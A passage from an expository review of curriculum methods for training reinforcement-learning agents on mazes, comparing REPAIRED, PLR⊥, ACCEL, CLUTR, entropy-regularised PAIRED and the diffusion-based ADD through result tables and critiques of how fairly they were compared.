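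*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that aiming only at the largest regret can also stall learning. Once the student's largest regret is as low as it can go, the teacher keeps choosing levels on which the student cannot improve, even if it could still improve on others. Mazes are prone to this because even an ideal explorer has some regret on a maze it has not seen before. In ordinary PLR, the random levels still provide some training outside the highest-regret levels.

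### REPAIRED: replay with a learned generator

Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED) replaces PLR⊥'s random generator with PAIRED's adversary. The protagonist and antagonist each have their own buffer. In some episodes, the adversary builds a new level and both agents play it. The adversary learns from the difference between their returns, but the agents do not learn. In the other episodes, each agent trains on a level from its own buffer, so the two may train on different mazes.

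The theorem gives a simpler result for REPAIRED than for PLR. Both teachers now maximize regret, so their objectives don't conflict and the extra term is zero at any replay rate. At an equilibrium, REPAIRED's protagonist would have a minimax-regret policy, as PAIRED's would.

Jiang and colleagues hoped that replay would compensate for the adversary's slow learning, but replay also gives the adversary fewer chances to learn. According to Jiang's thesis, the replay rate for REPAIRED in the mazes was 0.95, so the adversary built a level in only one episode out of 20. Its mazes grew complex quickly at first, but PAIRED's later overtook them in complexity.

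### The 25-wall experiment

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave every method a budget of 25 walls. They trained ten students per method for 250 million steps and tested them on eight layouts, with 100 attempts per layout. They also trained PLR⊥ for 500 million steps, which gave its student about as many updates as a student gets under ordinary PLR in 250 million.

| Layout | DR | Minimax | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥, 500M |
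|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
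| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Most of the standard errors are 0.1, so a difference of 0.1 on a single layout means little. Jiang's thesis calls the same numbers solve rates.

PLR⊥ has the best average at 250 million steps. Its advantage over domain randomization comes mostly from the two labyrinths, the two branching mazes and PerfectMaze, where it averages 0.54 and domain randomization averages 0.14. On the corridor and room layouts, both average 0.77. Training on random levels was evidently enough for students to learn to get through doorways and try one corridor after another. Replay helped with long spirals and forking passages, where Jiang and colleagues noticed that PLR⊥ students roughly followed the right-hand wall.

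Domain randomization did surprisingly well against the learned teachers. It beat PAIRED on four of the eight layouts, including by 0.7 on SixteenRooms2, and tied with it on two. PAIRED was ahead only on Labyrinth and Maze2, by 0.1 each time. REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED's learned adversary, was a statistically significant improvement over PAIRED. But with this wall budget and training time, it only matched random wall placement on average, since the eight scores for REPAIRED and for domain randomization both add up to 3.0.

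Comparing PLR with PLR⊥ is a fairly direct test of the advice drawn from the theorem, since both used the same score and replay settings. At 250 million steps, PLR⊥ was ahead, 0.6 to 0.5, after half as many updates. The significant advantage that Jiang and colleagues report over both PLR and domain randomization is for students with equal numbers of updates. That comparison puts PLR⊥ at 500 million steps against the others at 250 million, so its student had played twice as much. Discarding the random episodes did no visible harm, but the maze results are weaker evidence that it helps when the amount of play is equal.

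The methods also differed in how much computing time they needed for the same number of steps. On the same type of processor, 250 million steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED or REPAIRED. A student trained with domain randomization could have taken roughly 600 million steps in the time PLR needed for 250 million.

Tuning may also have favored replay, because PLR had more settings to tune on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze than domain randomization did: two replay rates, three buffer sizes, two temperatures and two scores. But the ranking is the same on the five layouts not used for tuning, where PLR⊥ averages 0.62, PLR 0.48, domain randomization 0.38, REPAIRED 0.36 and PAIRED 0.12. Two of those five, Labyrinth2 and SixteenRooms2, closely resemble mazes used for tuning. LargeCorridor and PerfectMaze do not, and PLR⊥ still leads domain randomization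 on them by 0.7 to 0.5.

### How random levels become a useful curriculum

PLR can only select levels that random placement produces, yet the levels it selected had increasingly long routes to the goal. Jiang and colleagues found that these routes grew longer much earlier in training than PAIRED's, which caught up later.

This is less surprising given how many levels PLR examines. At a replay rate of 0.5, about 125 million of the 250 million steps are on new levels. With up to 250 steps per episode, that is roughly half a million levels. Even if only one level in 120 contains a straight run of five wall cells, there would be around 4,000 such levels, about as many as the buffer can hold. PLR does not look for walls, and the student may not find all these levels difficult. But any method that can pick out a small share of the levels and repeat them has many with this structure to choose from,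 even though they are rare under domain randomization.

Jiang and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation of their results, that only a few features of a maze may greatly affect regret. Random search would then find difficult levels easily, and could adapt to changes in the student faster than a network that has to learn to build differently. By the same reasoning, replay might lose its advantage in a larger design space, where useful levels could be too rare to find by chance, a limitation they acknowledge.

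### Fifty walls for everyone

In Dennis and colleagues' experiment, PAIRED had twice the wall budget of domain randomization. In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues report that when both methods had 50 walls, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization.

| Experiment | DR's budget | PAIRED's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25 | 50 | PAIRED clearly ahead on the hard layouts |
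| 2021, main experiment | 25 | 25 | DR ahead, with a mean of 0.4 against 0.2 |
| 2021, appendix | 50 | 50 | DR ahead |

PAIRED lost its advantage at both sizes when the budgets were equal. This undermines the 2020 result as evidence that a learned adversary transfers better than random levels, but it does not affect the 2020 comparison between PAIRED and minimax, which had the same budget.

The 2021 experiments changed the 2020 setup. PAIRED trained for 250 or 500 million steps instead of 3 billion, the students saw a wider patch of the maze, and the adversary placed the agent and goal last instead of first. PAIRED might have done better with more training or the original order. But nobody had yet shown that, averaged across these layouts, it beat training on random levels with the same number of walls.

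The 50-wall results also weakened the case for replay. After about 500 million steps, domain randomization, PLR, PLR⊥ and REPAIRED all came close to solving most of the test mazes every time. They were less reliable on Maze and PerfectMaze, but did not differ markedly there. Jiang and colleagues published these results as plots, without a table like the one for 25 walls.

Doubling the wall budget less than doubles the number of walls, but it makes structures of several walls much more common. Levels with a straight run of five wall cells become more than 20 times as frequent, and dead ends (open cells with walls on three sides) rise from about four per level to about ten. A student that trains on these denser levels regularly has to walk around long obstacles and back out of dead ends, as Labyrinth and Maze require.

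The additional walls also make the training levels more like the test mazes. An average random level is then about as crowded as a block of sixteen rooms, although its walls are in different places.

### What the choice of 25 walls implies

Jiang and colleagues made 25 walls their main setting because they thought the 50-wall setting was too easy to reveal differences between the methods. This argument is reasonable for the layouts that every method solved, since methods with nearly perfect scores can't be ranked.

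The argument is less convincing for Maze and PerfectMaze. Students trained with 50 walls still had room to improve on both, but replay gave them no marked advantage. With 25 walls, the budget in the main experiment, replay had beaten domain randomization by 0.6 on Maze and 0.3 on PerfectMaze, which were among its largest gains. The benefit of replay therefore depended on how many walls the random generator could place.

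Changing the wall budget also appears to have helped more than changing the method. PLR⊥ with 25 walls reached an average of 0.7 after 500 million steps. Plain random levels with 50 walls produced students that solved most layouts almost perfectly after the same number of steps. Anyone who only wanted a good maze-solver could have tried a few wall budgets on validation mazes, without a buffer or an estimate of regret.

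Jiang and colleagues instead conclude from the same results that adapting the training levels to the student matters a great deal, because performance depends so heavily on the wall budget. They argue that replay is a way to do this when the random distribution is poor. A designer who doesn't know what the agent will face may be unable to tell whether 25 walls or 50 is better. In a simulator with dozens of settings instead of one, trying different distributions by hand soon becomes impractical.

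The 25-wall results support this argument. PLR⊥ started with the same sparse random levels as domain randomization, but replay helped its student learn much of what it would otherwise have missed. Results on the second task, driving a simulated car, also support the argument. Training on random tracks produced moderately good drivers, with an average return of 341 on 20 copies of Formula One circuits. PLR⊥ raised this to 534, while REPAIRED reached 293 and PAIRED only 19. Replay can thus help even when random levels already work fairly well, though in the mazes its advantage largely disappeared once the random levels had enough walls.

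Jiang's thesis moved the explanation of the wall budgets from the appendix into the main text. Later papers did not settle on a single budget. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* tests its methods with both a strict budget of 25 walls and random levels of 0 to 60 walls, and treats the sparse 25-wall grids as the harder test of transfer.

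## 2022: ACCEL and much larger mazes

PLR⊥ can only replay randomly generated levels. If one contains a useful dead end, the student may practise on it many times, but the teacher never lengthens it. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) also makes small random changes to levels the student has replayed and keeps the versions that score well. The method first appeared in a 2021 workshop paper, *That Escalated Quickly*. Parker-Holder and colleagues developed it further in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, the source of the maze results below.

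ACCEL borrows from evolutionary methods such as POET, which keeps a terrain only if the simulated walker's return on it falls within a hand-set range of 50 to 300. ACCEL instead selects levels using a score that requires no knowledge of the task. It also trains one student instead of a population, so a run fits on a single graphics processor.

### The editing loop

ACCEL keeps a buffer of 4,000 levels and chooses replays by score and staleness, as PLR⊥ does. It starts by filling part of the buffer from a generator, which may place walls at random or produce only empty rooms. Training then repeats this cycle:

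1. With probability 0.2, the student plays new levels from the generator without learning from them. Those that score high enough enter the buffer, and the cycle starts again.
2. Otherwise, the student replays levels from the buffer, and PPO updates the policy.
3. An editor makes five random changes to some of the replayed levels. A change can add a wall, remove a wall or move the goal. If a new wall lands on the goal or the agent, the editor finds another place for it.
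4. The student plays the edited levels without learning from them, and ACCEL scores them.
5. Edited levels that score high enough enter the buffer, where the student can replay them and the editor can change them again.

The score is positive value loss, which measures how far an episode exceeded the value function's predictions. Parker-Holder and colleagues also used it for their PLR⊥ baseline, in place of the MaxMC score from 2021.

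Because the student learns only from replayed levels, ACCEL inherits PLR⊥'s guarantee of a minimax-regret policy at a Nash equilibrium, along with the doubts about whether training reaches one. Repeated edits can in principle turn any layout into any other, so ACCEL's teacher could build Labyrinth, though it almost certainly never will. PLR⊥'s teacher can't build it because its levels have at most 60 walls.

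Sources disagree about which levels the editor changes. According to Parker-Holder and colleagues, it picks the four easiest levels in each batch, those with the highest return minus score, and so makes mastered levels challenging again. Jiang's thesis reverses the sign, so the editor picks one level with a high score and a low return, to bring it within the student's reach. Both report identical test results, so at least one description must be wrong. The choice may not matter much, since editing every level in the batch worked nearly as well.

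### One level through several edits

The following lineage is invented, but its scores follow the rules above. The example assumes that the value function exactly predicts the student's average return on each level, and that the scored attempt succeeds on every level the student ever solves. Scores are computed at the first step, without discounting, and a level needs a score of at least 0.10 to enter the buffer.

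| Level | Edited from | Change | Shortest route | Student's success rate | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | empty room | 10 steps | 50% | 0.48 | enters buffer |
| B | A | four walls added, goal moved to a far corner | 25 steps | 50% | 0.45 | enters buffer |
| C | B | new walls seal off the goal | none | 0% | 0 | discarded |
| D | B | new walls leave one narrow gap | 40 steps | 25% | 0.63 | enters buffer |
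| E | D | a removed wall opens a shortcut | 12 steps | 100% | 0 | discarded |

The student trains on A, B and D. Playing the bad edits, C and E, takes some time but never affects the policy. A random generator would rarely produce level D, but here editing reaches it from an empty room in only two rounds.

Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze's lineage through 63 rounds. They took the versions from rounds 27, 45, 53 and 63 and tested four saved copies of the student on each, from 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. All four copies could solve the round-27 maze, which had the highest score for the 5,000-update student. On the round-63 maze, only the 15,000- and 20,000-update copies achieved a high return. Results were similar across 20 levels from the final buffer and their ancestors. The 5,000-update student reliably solved only mazes with few walls and short routes, while the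 20,000-update student solved almost all of them.

### How smooth regret has to be

ACCEL assumes that regret varies smoothly with a level's layout, so that a few edits to a high-regret level usually produce another. If this holds, ACCEL can generate many useful levels from one high-regret level.

Mazes can violate this assumption badly. Adding one wall can seal a corridor, and removing one can shorten a 100-step route to 10 steps. ACCEL can handle such jumps because it scores every edited level before the student trains on it, so only a reasonable share of the edits need to work.

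That share probably falls as mazes get harder. Suppose a level has only one route to the goal and all five edits add walls to random cells. The route stays open 63% of the time if it covers 15 of the 169 cells, but 7% of the time if it covers 70. Real edits block the route less often, since some remove walls or move the goal, but they are still much more likely to block a long corridor than a short one.

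An edited level can also be too similar to its parent. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) applies ACCEL to MiniGrid problems in which the teacher designs both the layout and the task. Reducing the number of edits to three, and especially to one, severely hurt performance, while raising it to 20 made almost no difference. Some of those edits changed the task, so the best number may differ in plain mazes, where Parker-Holder and colleagues used five without tuning it.

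"Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design" suggests that edited levels are useful because they vary. In one example, three descendants of the same level look much alike from the student's starting position but require different behaviour. In the first, the student can reach the goal by going up or left; in the second, the goal is to the left; in the third, the way left is blocked. A student that memorized one response would fail on some of these levels, so it has to explore. Edits away from the student's route may also help, by changing what it sees without changing what it should do.

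### Results on twelve mazes

For the main experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained domain randomization and PLR⊥ on random levels with 0 to 60 walls. They ran one version of ACCEL with the same generator and another that started from empty rooms. They trained five students with each method for 20,000 updates, then gave each student 100 attempts at every layout. The table gives average solve rates.

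| Layout | DR | PLR⊥ | ACCEL, same generator | ACCEL, empty rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| SimpleCrossing | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| FourRooms | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| SmallCorridor | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Labyrinth | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
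| Labyrinth2 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Maze2 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Maze3 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Both versions of ACCEL have a significantly higher mean than PLR⊥. PAIRED averaged 0.39 and minimax 0.05, though those students came from the 2021 experiments.

ACCEL's advantage over PLR⊥ is largest on layouts with long or branching passages. On the two labyrinths, the three branching mazes and PerfectMaze, PLR⊥ averages 0.64 and ACCEL with the same generator averages 0.87. On the other six layouts, they average 0.77 and 0.88. Labyrinth has one of the biggest gaps, with 0.55 for PLR⊥ and 0.97 for ACCEL. Maze is an exception, since ACCEL beat PLR⊥ there only when it started from empty rooms. Individual entries are uncertain because students trained the same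 way often differed widely, with standard errors of up to 0.26.

PLR⊥ had a modest and uneven advantage over domain randomization, which trains on random levels. Domain randomization did better on FourRooms and SmallCorridor and slightly better on SixteenRooms2. PLR⊥ led on LargeCorridor, but by little more than one standard error. As in 2021, replay helped less with rooms and corridors than with branching mazes.

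Comparing students after equal numbers of updates also favours the methods that play extra levels without learning from them. Each update uses 8,192 steps of experience (32 copies of the environment for 256 steps each), so 20,000 updates take 164 million steps with domain randomization. Parker-Holder and colleagues list 327 million steps for PLR⊥ and 369 million for ACCEL. With as many steps as ACCEL, the domain-randomization students could have made about 45,000 updates. ACCEL used only 13% more steps than PLR⊥.

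Tuning is unlikely to explain the ranking. Parker-Holder and colleagues again chose settings on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, and searched over several options that only ACCEL has. But on the other nine layouts, the means are 0.63 for domain randomization, 0.72 for PLR⊥, and 0.89 and 0.91 for the two versions of ACCEL, almost the same as on all twelve.

### Perfect mazes of 51×51 and 101×101 cells

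Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested each of the same students on 100 perfect mazes of 51×51 cells, and then on 101×101 mazes. Editing on a 15×15 grid cannot produce mazes of either size.

| Method | 51×51 | 101×101 |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, empty rooms | 53% | 8% |
| ACCEL, same generator | 52% | 7% |
| PLR⊥ | 25% | 4% |
| DR | described as failing | 4% |

The 51×51 result is strong evidence that ACCEL's students learned something that works beyond the size of their training grid. They solved about half the mazes, twice as many as PLR⊥'s students, and these mazes have more than 11 times the area of any training level. Domain randomization is described as failing, which presumably means a very low solve rate rather than zero, because its students solved 4% of the larger mazes.

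The 101×101 result is much weaker evidence. With five students tested on 100 mazes each, 4% is 20 successes and 8% is 40, so a single good student could account for most of the difference.

Parker-Holder and colleagues suspected that memory now limited the agent more than the curriculum did, because the LSTM would have to store all the paths the agent had tried. However, successful agents roughly followed one wall, and a perfect wall-follower hardly needs a memory. It would also have just enough steps to finish, since a full tour, including turns, takes at most about 5,000 steps in a 51×51 maze and about 20,000 in a 101×101 maze, both just within the step limits.

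The students may instead have followed the wall imperfectly. If they made unrecoverable errors at a constant rate per stretch of maze, quadrupling the area would reduce a solve rate of 53% to 0.53⁴, or about 8%, as it did for ACCEL. The match may be a coincidence, since the same calculation predicts 0.4% for PLR⊥, whose students solved 4%. Averages over students of different abilities can also hide how individual students fail.

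### Replay, editing and the empty start

The main results show roughly how much each part of ACCEL contributed to its advantage over random levels. Replay raised the mean from 0.62 to 0.71, although it also doubled the amount of play. Adding edits, with the same generator, raised the mean to 0.88. Starting from empty rooms raised it to 0.90, an increase well within the margin of error.

Starting from easy levels mattered much more in a second task, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The mean return was 61 with domain randomization, 103 with PLR⊥, and 141 with ACCEL starting from random terrain or 203 starting from easy terrain. Random terrain is often too hard for a robot that can't yet walk, whereas a random maze with few walls is already easy, which may explain why an easier start helps so little in mazes.

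Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested the editing step by replacing parts of ACCEL and training each version for 10,000 updates. All versions used the generator with 0 to 60 walls. The means cover eleven layouts and exclude PerfectMaze.

| Version | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| ACCEL | 0.79 |
| Edits the whole replayed batch | 0.76 |
| Learned editor | 0.74 |
| No editor: new random levels in place of edited ones | 0.58 |

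Removing the editor lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.42 on the labyrinths and branching mazes, but only from 0.80 to 0.75 on the rooms and corridors. A neural network trained to make high-scoring edits did no better than random edits, so training the teacher gave no visible advantage here either.

ACCEL without its editor is almost the same method as PLR⊥. Both replay high-scoring random levels and play roughly one batch of new levels for every batch of training. Yet Parker-Holder and colleagues report 0.69 for PLR⊥, which is 0.11 higher. If that figure comes from the same point in training, the gap between these two nearly identical methods is about half the gap between ACCEL with and without its editor. The size of the editing effect is therefore uncertain, because ACCEL leads the version without an editor by 0.21 and PLR⊥ by 0.10.

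Editing can also fill the buffer with near-copies of a few successful ancestors. Parker-Holder and colleagues examined this on a small grid where touching lava ends the episode. Ten starting levels produced a much larger share of the top-scoring levels with a buffer of 4,000 and no new random levels than with a buffer of 10,000 and 10% new random levels. The student with the more varied buffer also did better on test levels. The researchers expect that keeping levels varied in larger design spaces will take more than changing these settings.

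### Regret or denser mazes?

ACCEL's training levels had significantly more walls and longer routes than those of the other methods. Parker-Holder and colleagues attribute this growing complexity to the pursuit of high regret. But the 2021 experiments had shown that extra walls alone could make domain randomization a strong method, so ACCEL's students may have transferred better simply because they trained in denser mazes.

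Random edits tend to add walls even without a score to guide them. Suppose each change picks a random cell and is equally likely to add or remove a wall. In a sparse maze, most removals hit open cells and do nothing, while most additions succeed. The wall count therefore drifts towards half the grid, or about 84 walls. Starting from an empty room, 40 rounds of five such changes give an average of 59 walls, or somewhat fewer if some changes move the goal. The generator for domain randomization and PLR⊥ averages 30 walls and never exceeds 60.

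The score still helps filter out unsolvable mazes, which random editing can't do. When half the cells are filled at random, most mazes have no route to the goal. ACCEL scores these near zero once the student has learned to expect little from them, so the buffer can accumulate dense mazes without filling up with impossible ones. But a simple route-finding program could also reject unsolvable mazes, without estimating regret.

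The domain randomization baseline doesn't rule out the density explanation either. In 2022 it had fewer walls per level than in the 50-wall experiment of 2021 and trained for about a third as long, so its mean of 0.62 doesn't show how well random levels would do with as many walls as ACCEL's.

The walking robot provides the best evidence that ACCEL offers more than harder levels. Its random generator already covered the full range of obstacle sizes, so ACCEL's advantage could not come from exceeding it. ACCEL still nearly doubled PLR⊥'s return when it started from easy terrain. Increasing the difficulty as the student improved clearly helped, but random terrain was often too hard for the student to learn from, which is less of a problem in the mazes.

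The editing ablation can't settle the matter for mazes, because removing the editor removes both the extra walls and the search for new high-scoring levels. Several other experiments could separate them:

- **Match the walls.** Record the wall counts and route lengths of the levels on which ACCEL's student trains, then train another student on random solvable levels with the same distribution. If it transfers as well, density and route length explain the gain.
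- **Edit without regret.** Keep every edited level that has a route to the goal, whatever its score, and replay levels uniformly. A large drop from ACCEL at similar wall counts would be evidence for the score.
- **Cap the walls.** Hold ACCEL's training levels to the same wall counts as PLR⊥'s. Any remaining advantage would have to come from the arrangement of the walls or the order of the levels.
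- **Shuffle the curriculum.** Give a new student the exact levels from a finished ACCEL run in random order. If it does as well as the original student, matching difficulty to the student's progress was unnecessary, although regret may still have helped to find good levels.

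## Learned level generators after PAIRED, 2022 to 2026

PLR⊥ and ACCEL select or edit random levels, and by 2022 both had scored well above PAIRED on the held-out mazes. Several groups kept working on neural networks that build levels. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged that random search may not scale to larger design spaces. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues add that replay and editing build good levels one by one, whereas a network might combine features it has learned from many levels.

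### Why PAIRED's generator is hard to train

PAIRED's adversary makes 52 choices to build a maze and receives a single reward at the end. If the antagonist beats the protagonist on that maze, a wall that closed a shortcut gets the same credit as one in an unused corner. PPO can distinguish the two only by averaging over many levels.

The adversary can also build the same maze in many orders. *CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of four walls in a row, which can be placed in 24 orders. A maze with 25 walls can be built in about 1.6 × 10^25 orders. The adversary sees the grid as it fills up, so it doesn't have to learn every order separately, but the 25-wall maze still has about 33 million partly built versions.

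The two students that solve the mazes keep changing, so the adversary's reward for any given maze changes too. Azad and colleagues point out that the adversary has to learn from this shifting reward both what mazes are like in general and which ones suit the students now.

PAIRED's adversary often stops exploring too soon. It first spreads its choices over the whole grid, and PPO then favours whichever choices happened to precede a high reward. Mediratta and colleagues tracked the entropy, or randomness, of these choices and found that it collapsed before training ended. The mazes became sparser at the same time, and many ended up as empty rooms, where students get no practice with corridors or dead ends.

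Azad and colleagues saw a similar phase in their own PAIRED runs. The mazes started out crowded, lost most of their walls for a long stretch, then settled at about 20 to 40 walls. Such a phase would hurt a run of 250 million steps more than one of 3 billion, which may be one reason PAIRED looked better in 2020 than in 2021.

### CLUTR: one choice per level

CLUTR (Curriculum Learning via Unsupervised Task Representation Learning) splits the adversary's work into two parts. One network learns a representation of mazes before any student starts training, so the teacher only has to learn which mazes to pick.

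The first network is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses each maze into 64 numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the maze from them. The encoder is meant to give similar mazes similar numbers, so that the teacher can move gradually from one kind of maze to another. Azad and colleagues trained the VAE on random mazes with up to 50 walls, using 1 million mazes in one experiment and 10 million in another. They wrote each maze as a list of cell numbers and sorted the walls, so that each set of walls had only one possible list. This stage takes little compute because no agent has to play the mazes.

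Student training then repeats four steps:

1. The teacher picks one point in the 64-dimensional space.
2. The decoder, which no longer changes, turns the point into a complete maze.
3. The protagonist and antagonist play the maze and learn from the ordinary maze reward.
4. The teacher receives the estimated regret as the reward for its one choice.

The teacher no longer has to assign credit for the reward across 52 successive choices, but it still has to set 64 numbers at once.

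Azad and colleagues compared CLUTR with PAIRED on 16 held-out mazes, with five runs per method. They tried both the standard regret estimate and the flexible one, in which either agent can act as the antagonist.

| Regret estimate | Training steps | CLUTR | PAIRED | Mazes where CLUTR led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 million | 64% | 44% | 14 of 16 |
| Flexible | 250 million | 58% | 43% | 13 of 16 |

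The reported gains of 45% and 35% are relative increases, equal to 20 and 15 percentage points. The table doesn't show which regret estimate is better, because the two experiments also differed in training time and the data for the VAE.

The evidence for why CLUTR works comes from the simulated racing car task. When Azad and colleagues let the decoder keep changing during student training, the average return fell by 29%. When they trained the VAE on unsorted lists, it fell by 31%, even with ten times as much data. Both weakened versions still scored more than seven times as high as PAIRED, but PAIRED averaged only 26 on this task, so almost any working method would have a large ratio.

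CLUTR could have beaten PAIRED on the mazes without its teacher having learned anything useful. Its decoder learned from random mazes, so even a teacher that picked points at random would give the student a steady supply of varied levels, whereas PAIRED's students spent a long stretch in nearly empty grids. Azad and colleagues generated mazes from random points and from an untrained teacher, but only to compare wall counts. CLUTR's counts gradually concentrated in the middle of the range, while the random ones stayed spread from 0 to 50. The teacher therefore learned to choose differently from chance, but the comparison doesn't show that its choices produced better students.

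The paper gives no solve rate for domain randomization on the mazes, but it reports that REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED, outperformed both CLUTR and PAIRED there. Azad and colleagues concede in their conclusion that PLR⊥, and even domain randomization, have done better than learned teachers such as theirs.

The CLUTR paper does compare against random levels in its racing experiments. CLUTR with flexible regret averaged 468 after 2 million steps, against 342 for domain randomization, which trains on random tracks, and 531 for PLR⊥ after 5 million. With standard regret, CLUTR averaged 276 after 5 million steps, which is worse than domain randomization. CLUTR improved on PAIRED most in racing, but even there its advantage over random levels depended on the regret estimate.

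### Entropy bonuses and copying between the students

Mediratta and colleagues kept PAIRED's wall-by-wall generator and changed how it and the students learn. To stop the generator from settling too early, they paid it for staying random:

objective = expected reward + c · entropy

The entropy of one choice is 0 if the generator always picks the same cell and about 5.1 if all 169 cells are equally likely. The constant c sets how strongly the generator is rewarded for randomness. The two students also received a small entropy bonus.

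A failure in the racing task prompted the other fix. The adversary found tracks that the antagonist could drive but the protagonist couldn't. The protagonist never caught up and still couldn't drive simple round tracks after 5 million steps. Because the gap between the two stayed large, the adversary kept earning its reward from easy tracks and had no incentive to build harder ones.

Mediratta and colleagues had the protagonist imitate the antagonist through behavioural cloning. At regular intervals, they added a penalty to the protagonist's training that grew with the difference between the two agents' action probabilities. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitated the protagonist.

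They tested the repairs on twelve mazes, with five runs per version. The table gives mean solve rates for the two training setups.

| Version | 25 walls | 0 to 60 walls |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| One-way copying | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Two-way copying | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 0.39 | 0.45 |
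| PLR⊥ | 0.64 | – |
| ACCEL | – | 0.61 |

The entropy bonus roughly doubled PAIRED's score in both setups. Copying helped less consistently. With 25 walls, one-way copying helped only when combined with the bonus, while with 0 to 60 walls it helped on its own but gave no further gain when combined with the bonus.

Two-way copying did worse than one-way copying in most comparisons. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that in the sparse mazes the two students were already about equally good, so the antagonist had nothing to gain from copying. Two-way copying may also weaken the adversary's reward, which depends on the performance gap between the students, because copying narrows that gap.

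With both repairs, PAIRED came close to PLR⊥ at 25 walls, where the difference of 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of PAIRED's score. But only PAIRED's students received an entropy bonus. Some of the improvement may come from the students exploring more, which could help under any teacher, including random placement. Neither maze table includes domain randomization.

A further experiment by Mediratta and colleagues weakens the case for learned generators. They replaced PAIRED's generator with ACCEL's random editor but still scored levels by the gap between the two students. With 0 to 60 walls, this version reached 0.50, about the same as the learned generator with an entropy bonus. Adding one-way copying raised it to 0.79, the highest score for any version of PAIRED in the paper. That result came from a separate comparison with ten runs per method, in which ACCEL scored 0.75.

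Within one paper, ACCEL's score rose from 0.61 with five runs to 0.75 with ten, so differences of 0.1 between methods are hard to interpret.

### ADD: steering a diffusion model towards high regret

*Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADD, which replaces the teacher trained by reinforcement learning with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from examples, and can then generate a new example from pure noise.

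Chung and colleagues trained their generator on 10 million random mazes with 0 to 60 walls. They stored each maze as a 13×13 image with one layer for the walls, one for the agent's start and direction, and one for the goal. Without guidance, the generator turns noise into another random maze in 50 steps.

To make the mazes suit the student, ADD adds an environment critic. This network predicts the range of returns that the current student is likely to get on a given maze. ADD estimates regret from the prediction:

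estimated regret = average of the best 15% of predicted returns − average of all predicted returns

If the student reaches the goal in half its attempts and earns 0.8 for each success, its best 15% of attempts average 0.8 and all its attempts average 0.4, so the estimated regret is the difference, 0.4. A maze that the student always solves equally fast scores 0, but a solvable maze that it never solves also scores 0. ADD shares this weakness with PAIRED and with the level scores used in replay.

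Because the critic is a neural network, ADD can calculate which small changes to the maze image would most increase the estimated regret. It nudges the image in that direction at each of the 50 steps. In theory, the finished mazes then follow this rule:

chance of generating a level ∝ chance under the random generator · exp(ω · estimated regret)

ADD sets the regret weight ω to 5 in the mazes. Relative to random generation, this makes a level with a regret of 0.4 about 7 times as likely as one with no regret, and a level with a regret of 0.8 about 55 times as likely. Setting ω to 0 would give random levels, while a very large ω would leave only the levels with the highest regret. ADD's teacher is therefore designed to keep its levels varied.

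This design avoids several of PAIRED's problems. The diffusion model generates all the walls together, so their order doesn't matter, and it can't collapse because it stays fixed while the student trains. The critic still has to be updated as the student changes, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that it always lags slightly, that its regret estimate could be far off, and that training may never reach the equilibrium their theory describes.

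ADD also uses every student episode for training. Its critic can estimate regret for an unplayed maze, so ADD doesn't need the separate scoring episodes that PLR⊥ and ACCEL use.

Chung and colleagues trained five students per method for 250 million steps and tested each 100 times on twelve mazes.

| Method | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| ADD | 0.85 |
| ACCEL | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization | 0.64 |
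| ADD without regret guidance | 0.63 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.63 |
| PAIRED | 0.59 |

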